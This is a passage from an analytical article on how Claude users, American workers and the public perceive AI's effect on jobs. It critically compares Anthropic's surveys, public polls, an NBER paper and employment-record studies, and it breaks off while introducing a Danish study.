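### Gains among the highest- and lowest-paid occupations

Anthropic compared gains across four groups of occupations, divided by median US wage. The gains were largest in the highest- and lowest-paid groups.

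The high gains reported in well-paid jobs fit Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude tended to cut the time for tasks that require more education by a larger percentage. Among broad occupational groups, people in management reported the largest gains, followed by those in computing. The high gains in well-paid jobs remained when Anthropic left out computing.

Leaving out computing jobs still leaves in the managers, most of whom were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. Someone starting a one-person company may be earning nothing yet, but the analysis assigns them the wage of an established manager. Some of the apparent advantage of high-paid work may therefore be an advantage of self-employment, whatever the person earns. Anthropic could check this by leaving out management too.

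Scientific and legal workers reported the smallest improvements, despite their high pay. One lawyer had given Claude very specific rules for reading a document, "but it diverges every time". In the March analysis, nearly half of lawyers had encountered unreliable answers themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual help with decisions. They may get good advice from AI but save little time because they have to check everything it produces.

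Some of the lowest-paid people reported gains in their ordinary work, such as a customer service representative who adapted earlier replies to new inquiries. Others reported gains from side projects. A delivery driver was starting an online shop with Claude's help, and a landscaper was building a music app. The driver's rating therefore doesn't measure any change in delivery work. The Decoder's *Claude survey* points out that the statistics group such people with software developers who use AI for their actual jobs, and that nobody measured whether the side projects succeeded.

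*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found no comparable uptick among the lowest-paid workers. The time that workers said AI saved them rose steeply with education, income and seniority. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and saved at least an hour a week. Only 9% saved eight hours or more, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

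The two results are compatible. Lazer and colleagues asked about time saved at work and included the 55% of workers who don't regularly use AI for their jobs. A delivery driver who uses Claude only for an online shop in the evenings could count as a non-user in their survey and as someone who gained a lot in Anthropic's. Their American survey is the better guide to low-paid workers as a whole. In the December interviews, some of the few low-paid workers who use Claude said they found it very useful, often for getting into a different line of work.

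### New abilities against faster work

Among users who explicitly mentioned productivity effects, 48% described a gain in scope (they could do new kinds of tasks) and 40% a gain in speed. One said, "I'm a non tech guy but now I'm a full stack developer". Smaller groups mentioned lower costs or better quality, often from checking code or contracts more thoroughly. One respondent, for example, used AI to do the work of a social media manager they could not afford.

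Users mentioned gains in scope more often than gains in speed, which The Decoder attributes partly to the absence of business users. People who take up AI on their own are more likely to try something new with it than employees whose company gave them a tool to speed up existing work. The interview probably contributed too, because someone who has just described what they would wish for with a magic wand may well think of the app they were finally able to build before they think of quicker emails.

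Which of the two ranks first also depends on the categories used. In March, Anthropic sorted respondents by how AI had already helped them, placing each in one category. Faster work and automated routine came first by a wide margin, at 32%. Only 9% had built something previously out of reach, and adding the 10% who had learned a new skill or subject brings the total to 19%.

Part of the explanation is that the March productivity category included developers who could now ship much more on their own, and the April classifier may have counted some of them under scope. A developer who finishes in a week what used to take a team three months has arguably gained both productivity and scope. An eight-point lead that a change of definition can reverse is too small to show which kind of gain matters more.

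The difference between gaining speed and gaining scope still matters for jobs. Faster work reduces the labour needed for a given amount of output, whereas new abilities let people take on work they could not do before, sometimes in competition with the specialists who used to do it. Anthropic's main text doesn't compare perceived job threat between the two groups.

### Who kept the benefit

About a quarter of respondents indicated who benefited from the gains. Most named themselves, citing faster tasks, wider abilities or more free time. Another 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. A smaller share said AI companies benefited, and fewer still thought AI would do more harm than good.

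Career stage made a difference here too, with 80% of senior professionals saying they personally benefited, compared with 60% of early-career workers. Business owners probably account for part of this gap, because an owner who saves time benefits as both worker and employer. If a third of the senior group were owners and all of them reported a personal benefit, the rate among the other senior professionals would be 70%, halving the gap.

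Independent work seems to make a large difference to who gains from AI. In the March analysis, 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, reported real economic gains, compared with 14% of institutional employees. Employees with side projects had the highest rate, at 58%.

The difference may arise because independent workers keep more of the benefit of working faster. A web designer who charges a fixed price per site and builds it in half the time can take on a second client or go home early. A salaried designer who does the same saves the employer money, but benefits only if the employer gives a raise or a shorter day. The independent designer's advantage may not last, though, since clients who know the work takes less time can ask for a lower price.

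But the 58% in particular is partly a product of the method. Many people with a side project will have mentioned it because AI had made it possible, and Claude could have recorded both the project and an economic gain from the same sentence. Employees whose side projects had nothing to do with AI would often not have mentioned them. Anthropic also interprets economic empowerment broadly. One of its examples is a healthcare worker who had launched an app without any experience of such work, and who doesn't say in the quote whether the app made money.

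Independent workers also reported more strain. Self-employed people were the most likely to mention both that AI saved them time and that the saving was partly an illusion. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all", because everyone now had to run faster to stay in place. Among freelance creatives, 23% reported an actual economic benefit, while 17% said AI was already making their income insecure.

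## What Claude users said when asked directly about their jobs

Unlike the December interviews, the Economic Index Survey asks every participant about work. Each month Anthropic invites a new random group of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The invitation appears as a banner in Claude, or arrives by email for people who use Claude only on a phone. Anthropic Interviewer still conducts the survey, but some questions are now multiple choice.

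For the results it published in June, Anthropic linked people's answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. It randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person from the chat site, Claude Code and Cowork (a tool for longer office tasks), and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

### Who answered

Roughly 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of American jobs. Another 23% were managers, compared with 7% of the American workforce. Only 12% were women. Few were drivers, cooks or construction workers.

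Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. For example, a founder who writes software with Claude is a manager in the survey but looks like a programmer in the usage records. The founder's sessions therefore count towards the observed exposure score for programmers rather than managers.

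The survey invited people at random, but they could decline, so the sample may not represent Claude's users as a whole. The five-session minimum also excluded occasional users, so respondents probably rely on Claude more than most users do.

### One in ten expected to lose their job

In the survey, 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job against their will within 12 months. When asked what was behind their forecasts, 38% of that group blamed AI, which is about 3.8% of all respondents, or some 370 people.

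The true share of people who think AI endangers their job could be higher than 3.8%. The question about causes was open-ended, so people again had to bring up AI themselves. Someone who answered that their company was short of money may have seen AI as a threat too. The figure also leaves out anyone who saw AI as the main danger but put the risk at, say, 30%.

This measure differs from the perceived job threat in the April report in several ways:

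| | December interviews | Economic Index Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the person's own job | No | Yes |
| What counts | AI is replacing or substantially reducing the person's role, or is likely to soon | Losing a job the person wants to keep |
| Period | Now or the near term | The next 12 months |
| Cause | AI only | Any, with AI counted if the person names it |
| Result | About 5%, estimated from the published slope | 10%, including 3.8% who blamed AI |

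The 5% and the 3.8% are close partly by coincidence, because the two measures count different people. Only the first would include a translator who has lost half their work to AI but doesn't expect to be dismissed, and only the second would include an office worker who fears dismissal but didn't mention it in December. Still, both suggest that far fewer Claude users fear losing their own job in the near term than the fifth who voiced some concern about displacement.

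Anthropic notes that 10% is slightly below the annual rate at which Americans lose their jobs, but that it may still be high for this sample because many respondents are knowledge workers in stable employment. However, the share of people who call an event likely is not comparable with how often it happens. If 100 people each have a 10% chance of losing their job, about ten will lose it, though none should have called it likely. A fair comparison would need the average probability people gave.

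### Respondents worried more about their colleagues

Over a third of respondents put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job in the next year above 60%. They were also more worried about job loss for others in general than for themselves.

As a forecast for one particular junior employee, 60% would be extraordinarily pessimistic. Some respondents may have been thinking of the chance that at least one of their junior colleagues would lose a job. In a team with ten juniors who each have an independent 10% risk, that chance is

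1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

People also know more about their own position than about a colleague's, and may judge the colleague's prospects by the news.

Respondents may be right that juniors are in trouble but wrong about how. The people Anthropic interviewed for its November company study had seen reduced hiring more than layoffs. When a company stops hiring graduates, no junior employee loses a job, and the graduates it would have hired are not there to be counted. The interviewees also said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. That fits the June survey, in which more than a third of respondents thought their own responsibilities would probably change significantly within a year.

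When asked directly, people in lower-income countries were more concerned about job loss. In the open interviews in December, people in richer regions had raised jobs and the economy more often. The two results are compatible because the direct question covers every cause of job loss, and jobs in poorer countries may be less secure for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the reversal suggests that people who don't mention jobs in an open interview don't necessarily feel secure in theirs.

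### How much of their work people thought AI could do

Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, today and in 12 months, with five bands to choose from, ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". It calls the answer for today "reported exposure". IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that 33% of respondents chose the band from 30% to 60%, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose the top band, which leaves about 49% who chose less than 30%.

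About half of users said AI can already do 30% or more of their work, and only 18% said it can do 60% or more. These bands do not support that report's headline, which says that about half of users think AI can already do at least half of their work.

Taking the midpoint of each band, as Anthropic does, gives an average between 32% and 39%, depending on how the bottom half split between the two lowest bands. Observed exposure for the same people would be about 18% if it averaged 36% for those in computing and 10% for everyone else. Respondents therefore put AI's share of their work at roughly twice what Claude's usage records show for their occupations, although broadly the same occupations are more exposed on both measures.

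Part of the gap arises because the two measures count different things. Observed exposure counts a task at half weight if people always work through it with Claude, and leaves out tasks that rarely appear in the records. The survey asked what AI *could* do, whether or not people use it that way. Anthropic also points out that not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks, so an individual's job can be more exposed than the average. But its conclusion that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for" goes beyond what the survey asked, since a manager can believe that AI could write the whole quarterly report and still write it personally.

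People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of context. The most experienced were especially likely to add building trust and managing people. Senior staff do more of that work, which could explain the difference. Beginners may also overestimate AI because they miss its mistakes. For example, a trainee lawyer may consider a contract finished when an experienced one would see that a clause is wrong.

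### The same progress expected everywhere

When asked how many of their tasks AI could do, close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today. About 18% thought AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks today, and over a third thought it could by next year. The expected increase was about the same in more and less exposed occupations, in rich and poor countries, and among new and experienced workers. Anthropic compares this broad increase to a "rising tide".

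AI may be improving at about the same pace in every kind of work. Or people may have no separate forecast for their own profession. Someone who has watched Claude improve for a year may add the same amount of improvement to whatever they think it can do today. All the respondents use Claude and see the same new versions come out, and a construction manager who uses it several times in three weeks is not typical of construction managers.

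The same increase in percentage points also means something different depending on AI's current share of a person's tasks. A 12-point rise is growth of 60% for someone who starts at 20%, but 27% for someone who starts at 45%. The bands are also too wide to show small differences, since someone who expects AI's share to rise from 35% to 55% stays in the same band. The result is good evidence that Claude users share a belief about progress, but only weakly supports the idea that progress will be even.

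In the August survey by Sacher and colleagues, American workers expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their work by 2030, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two surveys' questions differ in wording, but Claude users apparently think AI can already do more of their work than American workers expect it to be able to do by 2030.

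Differences within occupations between people who use Claude regularly and people who don't probably explain this better than the large number of programmers in the sample. If 45% of people in computing and 31% of everyone else expected AI to be able to do most of their work next year, the figure for the whole sample would be about 35%. Reducing computing to its 4% share of American jobs would lower that only to about 32%.

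Anthropic could also have used the survey to test the April report's link between exposure and worry, because it had each person's occupation, that occupation's exposure score and a direct answer about losing their job. The main text of its June report compares exposure with what people think AI can do, but not with how likely they think they are to lose their job.

### Why heavy delegators were optimistic

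In April, the people who reported the largest speedups felt most threatened, while in June, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their work. The two results come from different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict.

For each person, Anthropic calculated the share of sessions in which Claude did a task with little or no input, such as translating a document. It also counted sessions in which the person only asked for adjustments, such as a more casual tone. It looked at whether people expected AI to have a positive effect over the next year on six aspects of their work: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. People who delegated more to Claude were more likely to expect a positive effect on all six, and the differences were largest for pay and finding a job.

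Delegating a lot isn't the same as gaining a lot of speed. Someone who hands Claude three short translations a week, and uses it for nothing else, delegates everything but may save only an hour. A programmer who discusses every function with Claude may finish a month's work in a week. In the June survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster, so many of the light delegators must have gained speed too. (82% reported gains in scope. Both figures are roughly double those from the December interviews, in which scope had come first.)

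The outcomes differ even more. In April, Anthropic counted people who felt threatened. In June, it counted people who expected a positive effect and put everyone else together, whether they expected harm or no change. Heavy delegators could therefore be both more optimistic and more worried, as in this invented example about job security:

| | Expect a positive effect | Expect no effect | Expect a negative effect |
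|---|---|---|---|
| Light delegators | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Heavy delegators | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Anthropic introduces this analysis by asking whether people who use Claude in more automated ways worry more about losing work. In the example, these people are twice as likely to worry, but Anthropic's method would show only that they are more optimistic. Repeating the analysis with negative answers, or with the 10% who thought they would probably lose their job, would answer the question.

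People can also believe that AI will do more of their work and that they will benefit. Respondents who delegated heavily to AI thought it could do a larger share of their tasks than others did, and were more likely to say it was making their skills more valuable on the job market. Just over half of all respondents hoped that in ten years AI would take over the tedious parts of their job. People who expect to benefit from AI may still think that colleagues who are slower to adopt it will suffer, which would fit respondents' greater worry about others.

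In one respect, the June result is more reliable than the April one, because its measure of delegation comes from usage records and not from the same interview as its measure of worry.

However, the records are noisy for individuals. If someone delegates in half of their sessions, the share measured in a random sample of 20 sessions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and in a sample of five it is 22. The real differences between people are not much larger. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower than men's, which Anthropic gives as 0.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 22 points. Random noise makes a link look weaker, so the true connection between delegation and optimism is probably stronger than the measured one.

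### Enthusiasm or real benefit

People who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more to it and expect better things from it, even if delegating does nothing for their careers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out. It assumed that early adopters are more enthusiastic and adjusted for how long people had been using Claude.ai, which hardly changed the results.

This check is weak because how long someone has used Claude is a poor measure of how they feel about it. If enthusiasm explained the whole link between delegation and optimism, and its correlation with time on Claude.ai was 0.3, controlling for that time would remove only about 9% (0.3²) of the link. Anthropic's estimates would barely change.

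Heavy delegators were more optimistic about all six aspects, which also points towards enthusiasm. Handing over whole tasks might well raise someone's pay, but it is less obvious why it would improve their contact with other people. A generally positive attitude to AI would make someone more optimistic about all six.

On the other hand, the share of respondents who said they learned more with AI stayed roughly flat, at about 68%, as delegation rose. If enthusiasm led heavy delegators to answer every question more positively, it should have raised this share too. But delegating may reduce learning, in which case the two effects could have cancelled out.

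Differences in people's jobs could produce the same pattern. If many of the managers in this survey are entrepreneurs, as they were in December, they may delegate heavily and keep the gains themselves. Country could also matter, since Anthropic had earlier found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, and the March report found more positive attitudes to AI in several poorer regions. The June report's main text does not mention adjusting this comparison for occupation, self-employment or country.

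Enthusiasm and self-employment probably explain a good part of the optimism, though some heavy delegators are surely benefiting and expect that to continue. The result is still evidence against the idea that people become more pessimistic about their own prospects as they hand more work to AI. It doesn't show that delegating more would make an anxious employee more secure.

By surveying the same people again a year later, Anthropic could see whether the heavy delegators had in fact got better pay or kept their jobs more often. This is harder to do because Anthropic invites a new group each month.

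### No later results by December

The monthly survey began in April, so it should have had about eight rounds by the start of December 2026, but Anthropic appears to have published results only in June. In mid-November, the last update listed on Anthropic's Economic Index page was still 26 June. The August survey by Sacher and colleagues and the November company interviews were separate projects with different participants, so they cannot show whether more than 10% of Claude users now expect to lose their jobs.

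## What polls of workers and the public found

While Claude was interviewing its users in December 2025, Anthropic was polling the American public, including people who never use AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December, in the first round of a series called the Anthropic Public Record. The sample came from YouGov's online panel, with quotas in each state and weights to match the population by age, gender, education and race. The margin of sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points.

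Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms from AI, marked those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

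Worry about job loss varied little by party or state. It was 67% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans, and ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa.

### Why 64% is so much higher than a fifth

In the poll, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss, while about 25% of the North Americans in the December interviews raised jobs or the economy. The two surveys overlapped by about a week, so events in between cannot explain the 39-point gap. Some of the gap comes from who answered, since 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day were worried, ten points fewer than in the general public. These daily users are a rough stand-in for Claude's users, some of whom use it only at home. If the stand-in is fair, the difference in who answered accounts for about ten points of the gap, and the difference in questions accounts for the other 29.

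Respondents to the poll reported more worries of every kind than people in the interviews did, because a list prompts people and marking an item takes little effort. Only the top three harms worried a majority, and each of the others worried between 27% and 50% of respondents. Added together, the percentages imply that the average respondent worried about 6.3 to 10.2 of the 20 harms, compared with 2.3 concerns per person in the interviews.

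Job loss made up 6% to 10% of the worries in the poll. In the interviews, jobs and the economy made up about 10%. The categories differ, but Americans in the poll seem to have been no more concerned about jobs, relative to their other worries, than Claude's users were.

The scoring also raised the figure, because Anthropic counted everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on the scale. The 64% therefore includes people who were only "somewhat worried". Anthropic let people choose only three of 17 hopes. If it had set the same limit for fears, the average harm could have scored at most 15%, but it scored at least 31%.

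The poll also asked about job loss as a harm of AI in general, so the 64% can include people who have no job to lose, such as a retired teacher who worries about her grandchildren's prospects.

### The same opinions measured in different ways

In a third kind of question, people estimate the probability that they will lose their job. In the invented example below, the same 100 workers answer all three kinds, with numbers chosen to give totals close to the published ones.

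| Workers | Chance they give of losing their own job to AI | Would mark job loss on a list | Would bring up jobs unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 15% | 24 | 5 |
| 20 | 35% | 20 | 7 |
| 10 | 85% | 10 | 8 |
| All 100 | 20% on average | 64 | 22 |

A pollster could correctly report that 64% of these workers worry about job loss, that 22% raise the subject themselves, or that they see a 20% risk on average. Only 10% think they will probably lose their job to AI. A newspaper that compared 64% from one survey with 22% from another might conclude that the first group was three times as worried, though both groups could hold the same opinions.

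### A one-in-five chance, on average

Jonathan Hartley of the University of Texas at Austin and three colleagues asked the probability question in a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. His co-authors are Filip Jolevski of the World Bank, Vitor Melo of the RAND Corporation and Brendan Moore of the University of Michigan. The four surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work.

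Workers estimated the probability "that you will lose your job due to generative AI" within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

Hartley and colleagues write that workers on average see a one-in-five chance of being displaced, but the typical worker's estimate is much lower. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% gave a probability below 5%. That group's average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged between about 33% and 38%. Workers who did use AI at work were less sure of their safety, with 40% giving a probability below 5% and 10% giving one above 50%.

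Naming AI in the question probably raised people's estimates. Hartley and colleagues cite estimates that American workers see a 13% to 18% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, which comes to 24% to 33% over two years. A 20% chance of losing the job to AI would mean that workers expect AI to cause between three fifths and four fifths of all job losses. In Anthropic's structured survey of Claude users, which let people name the cause themselves, only 38% of those who expected to lose their job blamed AI. The two surveys covered different people and periods, but it is hard to believe that Claude users see AI as so much smaller a threat than other workers do.

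The average also leaves out people who had never heard of generative AI, because the survey ended for them before this question. They would presumably have given low numbers.

### An independent poll on people's own jobs

Gallup asks American workers whether they worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% did in September 2026, up seven points in a year. If that share rose steadily, it was about 22% in December 2025, when 64% of Americans in the Public Record were worried about job loss. On that estimate, the share who feared for their own job was about a third of the share who worried about jobs in general, even though Gallup asked about any technology and not just AI.

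The 64% does not look exaggerated as a measure of what Americans think about jobs in general. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The two shares are close, though expecting fewer jobs is not quite the same as worrying about it.

Gallup's figure is harder to reconcile with the December interviews, in which only about 5% of Claude users seem to have reported a threat to their own job. Claude's users work disproportionately in occupations where AI does a lot, so one would expect them to worry more than the average worker. Some of the difference arises because people can worry that something could happen without saying it is happening or likely to happen soon. But many interviewees probably had some worry about their own job and never mentioned it.

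### Whether using AI raises or lowers worry

In the Public Record, people who used AI were less worried about job loss than people who did not, but in the NBER paper, AI users thought their jobs were in more danger than non-users did. The results of a third survey, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, fall in between.

| What the survey measured | People who use AI | Comparison group |
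|---|---|---|
| Worry about job loss from AI (Public Record) | 54% of daily users at work | 70% of people who don't use AI |
| Belief that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates (Elon) | 80% of those who used a chatbot in the past week | 83% of all adults |
| Average chance of losing one's own job to AI within two years (Hartley and colleagues) | 25% among users at work | 18% among other workers |

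The gap between chatbot users and non-users is slightly larger than the gap between users and all adults in the Elon poll, because "all adults" includes the users. If half of adults had used a chatbot that week, the share of non-users expecting a net loss of jobs would be 86%, six points higher than among users.

The three results are compatible because the questions differ. A programmer who uses AI all day and enjoys it may expect the economy to adapt but still put the chance of losing their own job at 30%. A cook who has never used a chatbot may worry a lot about AI's effect on the country but feel that their own job is quite safe.

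Anthropic suggests that people who use AI at work worry less about jobs because they learn to work with it or see its limits. Both may be true, but daily users were also 16 points less worried about cognitive dependency (46% compared with 62%), which suggests a more general cause. Learning what AI can do in one's job might well ease worry about jobs, but it is less obvious why it should ease worry about dependency by the same amount. The simpler explanation is that people who feel at ease with AI are more likely to use it.

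Anthropic suspects the same of the heaviest AI users, the 6% of Americans who use AI every day for both work and personal use. They were less worried than the public about every harm listed. Nearly two thirds described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

Another Gallup survey found that workers who use AI are more likely to already hold quality jobs (Jones 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*). These workers may feel secure for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rare skill or a profitable employer.

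Education works in the opposite direction. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high-school education or less. Hartley and colleagues found that educated workers use AI much more. Comparing users and non-users with the same education would therefore probably widen the 16-point gap. (Anthropic infers from the education result that the workers most worried about displacement are those whose work overlaps most with what AI does. That goes too far, because many respondents were not workers and the question was about jobs in general.)

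Occupation explains some of the NBER result, but apparently not much. Workers averaged 21% in the more exposed half of occupations and 16% in the less exposed half. If 45% of the first group and 25% of the second use AI at work, and using it makes no difference to worry within either group, users would average 19.2% and non-users 18.1%, a gap of about one point. The actual gap is seven points. A finer division of occupations would explain more, but fear also rose with hours of use among people in the same broad occupational group.

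The seven-point gap may understate the difference. In most waves of the survey, only people who used AI at work got the probability question, and other workers first got it in March 2026. If the 25% combines answers from all those waves, it includes some from early 2025, when Gallup's figures suggest workers were less afraid.

The NBER paper is the better evidence about people's own jobs, because it included direct questions about them and the Public Record did not. It does not show that using AI causes people to fear losing their jobs. In their analysis of employment, Hartley and colleagues raise the possibility that struggling companies push their staff to use AI to produce more with less. Those employees would use AI more and have good reason to fear for their jobs, even if nothing they saw the AI do had alarmed them.

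Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a random half of a workforce access to AI and asking everyone both questions before and after.

### American adults and Anthropic's staff

In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues put mostly the same questions about the future of AI to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults through an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled its own staff. Among the adults, 39% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, compared with 91% of the staff.

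Despite that difference, people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups probably agree on how the labour market works but differ in their experience of what AI can do. Their figures on speed support this, since 26% of American adults who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff.

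This fits the idea behind the NBER result, that people who see AI do more of their work expect it to replace more workers. But expecting unemployment in general is different from fearing for one's own job. An Anthropic engineer might expect millions of people to lose their jobs and still feel confident of staying at the company or finding another job.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that between 12% and 21% of the American adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and leaves them out of each result. If they were included, the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery would be between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. In the Public Record, Anthropic kept such people in the total, which lowers the percentages. The employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

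Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate study, asked the public, academic economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and employees of AI companies to forecast the economy directly. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5% a year and only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Anthropic's staff may be more bullish than employees of other AI companies, but the public's figure was also more than twice as high when a model calculated it from people's answers. People can expect AI to become extremely capable without expecting the economic upheaval that a model would predict from it.

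## What employment records show

Claude users in more exposed occupations felt threatened more often. If AI had already put many people in those occupations out of work, unemployment there should have risen relative to other occupations. In Anthropic's March 2026 labour-market study, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for such a rise, using the same observed exposure scores that the April report later compared with users' worry.

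The data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey that asks unemployed people about their last job. The study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who have no exposure, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures how the gap between two groups changes. For example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 4% in the exposed group and from 5% to 5.5% in the other, the estimate would be half a percentage point. The method removes the effect of a recession that hits both groups equally, but it also misses any effect of AI that is equal in both groups.

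Unemployment in the two groups has followed much the same course since the pandemic. It has risen slightly in the exposed group relative to the other, but the change is indistinguishable from zero.

The method would easily have detected mass layoffs. If employers had dismissed the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment in the top quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. Massenkoff and McCrory expect they would also detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which that group's unemployment doubles from 3% to 6%. McCrory still saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June.

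### Fewer young people started exposed jobs

Unemployment was also flat among young workers in exposed occupations. But unemployment figures can leave out graduates who fail to find a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report and may stop looking. So Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month.

About 2% of young workers started a job in an occupation with no exposure each month, and that rate held steady. From 2024, the rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, which is only just statistically significant. No such fall was found among workers over 25.

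The average includes 2023, before the two rates visibly diverged, so the more recent fall is probably larger than 14%. If the rate for exposed jobs also started near 2%, a drop of half a point would be a fall of about a quarter. (Anyone who read the study in its first few days may remember the opposite result. TechInformed notes that the chart of job starts had its labels reversed until Anthropic corrected it on 8 March.)

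Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different work or gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than they record whether someone has a job.

Earlier research had already drawn attention to this age group, so its barely significant result deserves less suspicion than it normally would, given that researchers who test enough groups will find something by chance. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had studied employment by age using records from the payroll company ADP. In an earlier version of their paper, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because employers hired fewer people rather than because more people left.

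They revised the paper in August 2026. According to *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a paper on how to interpret such studies, the new version gives a 19% gap for young workers in the most exposed two fifths of occupations. Meng and Chen add that the estimate shrinks when the analysis accounts for education, and that part of the decline came before generative AI.

Other researchers have found similar declines with different data. Tucker's 2026 study, which compares detailed groups of employers by industry and state, found a 12.4% fall in employment among people aged 22 to 24. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff within companies, but Baird and colleagues reported a positive association for entry-level hiring. Most of the evidence still suggests that young Americans have found it harder to get into exposed occupations, though it is much less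 clear how far AI is responsible.

### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that these jobs began deteriorating too early for generative AI to be the main cause. They used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group and state were to be claiming benefits.

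The risk of losing a job is normally 20% to 80% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Programmers, for example, lose their jobs less often than construction workers. The gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some later quarters. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of continuing to rise. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured exposure with records of Claude use.

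Frank and colleagues, like Massenkoff and McCrory, found little change after late 2022. They saw a deterioration because they also looked at the months just before then.

Interest rates seem to explain much of the apparent effect of AI in employment records. The US central bank began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations narrowed as rates rose. Once a statistical model included this relationship, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more. Without interest rates in the model, the same data seemed to show a large effect of AI.

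That is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as the moment AI arrived. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because many things changed in 2022 and a model with one national interest rate cannot easily separate their effects. Technology companies, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the interest-rate explanation in a February 2026 note and found that occupations exposed to AI were no more sensitive to rates than others, at least on the proxy they used. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in young people's employment to monetary policy.

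New graduates often cannot claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. Those who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates had, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. But in the payroll data, once the analysis adjusts for differences between companies, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. Higher interest rates could therefore have started the hiring slump and AI could have prolonged it.

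Young people also tend to suffer first when hiring slows for any reason. Meng and Chen note similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. AI may well have contributed to the recent decline, but nobody has yet convincingly separated its effect from those of other causes.

### Danish workers with and without chatbots

The American studies compare occupations, and most do not record which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared people and workplaces directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. The late 2024 round drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

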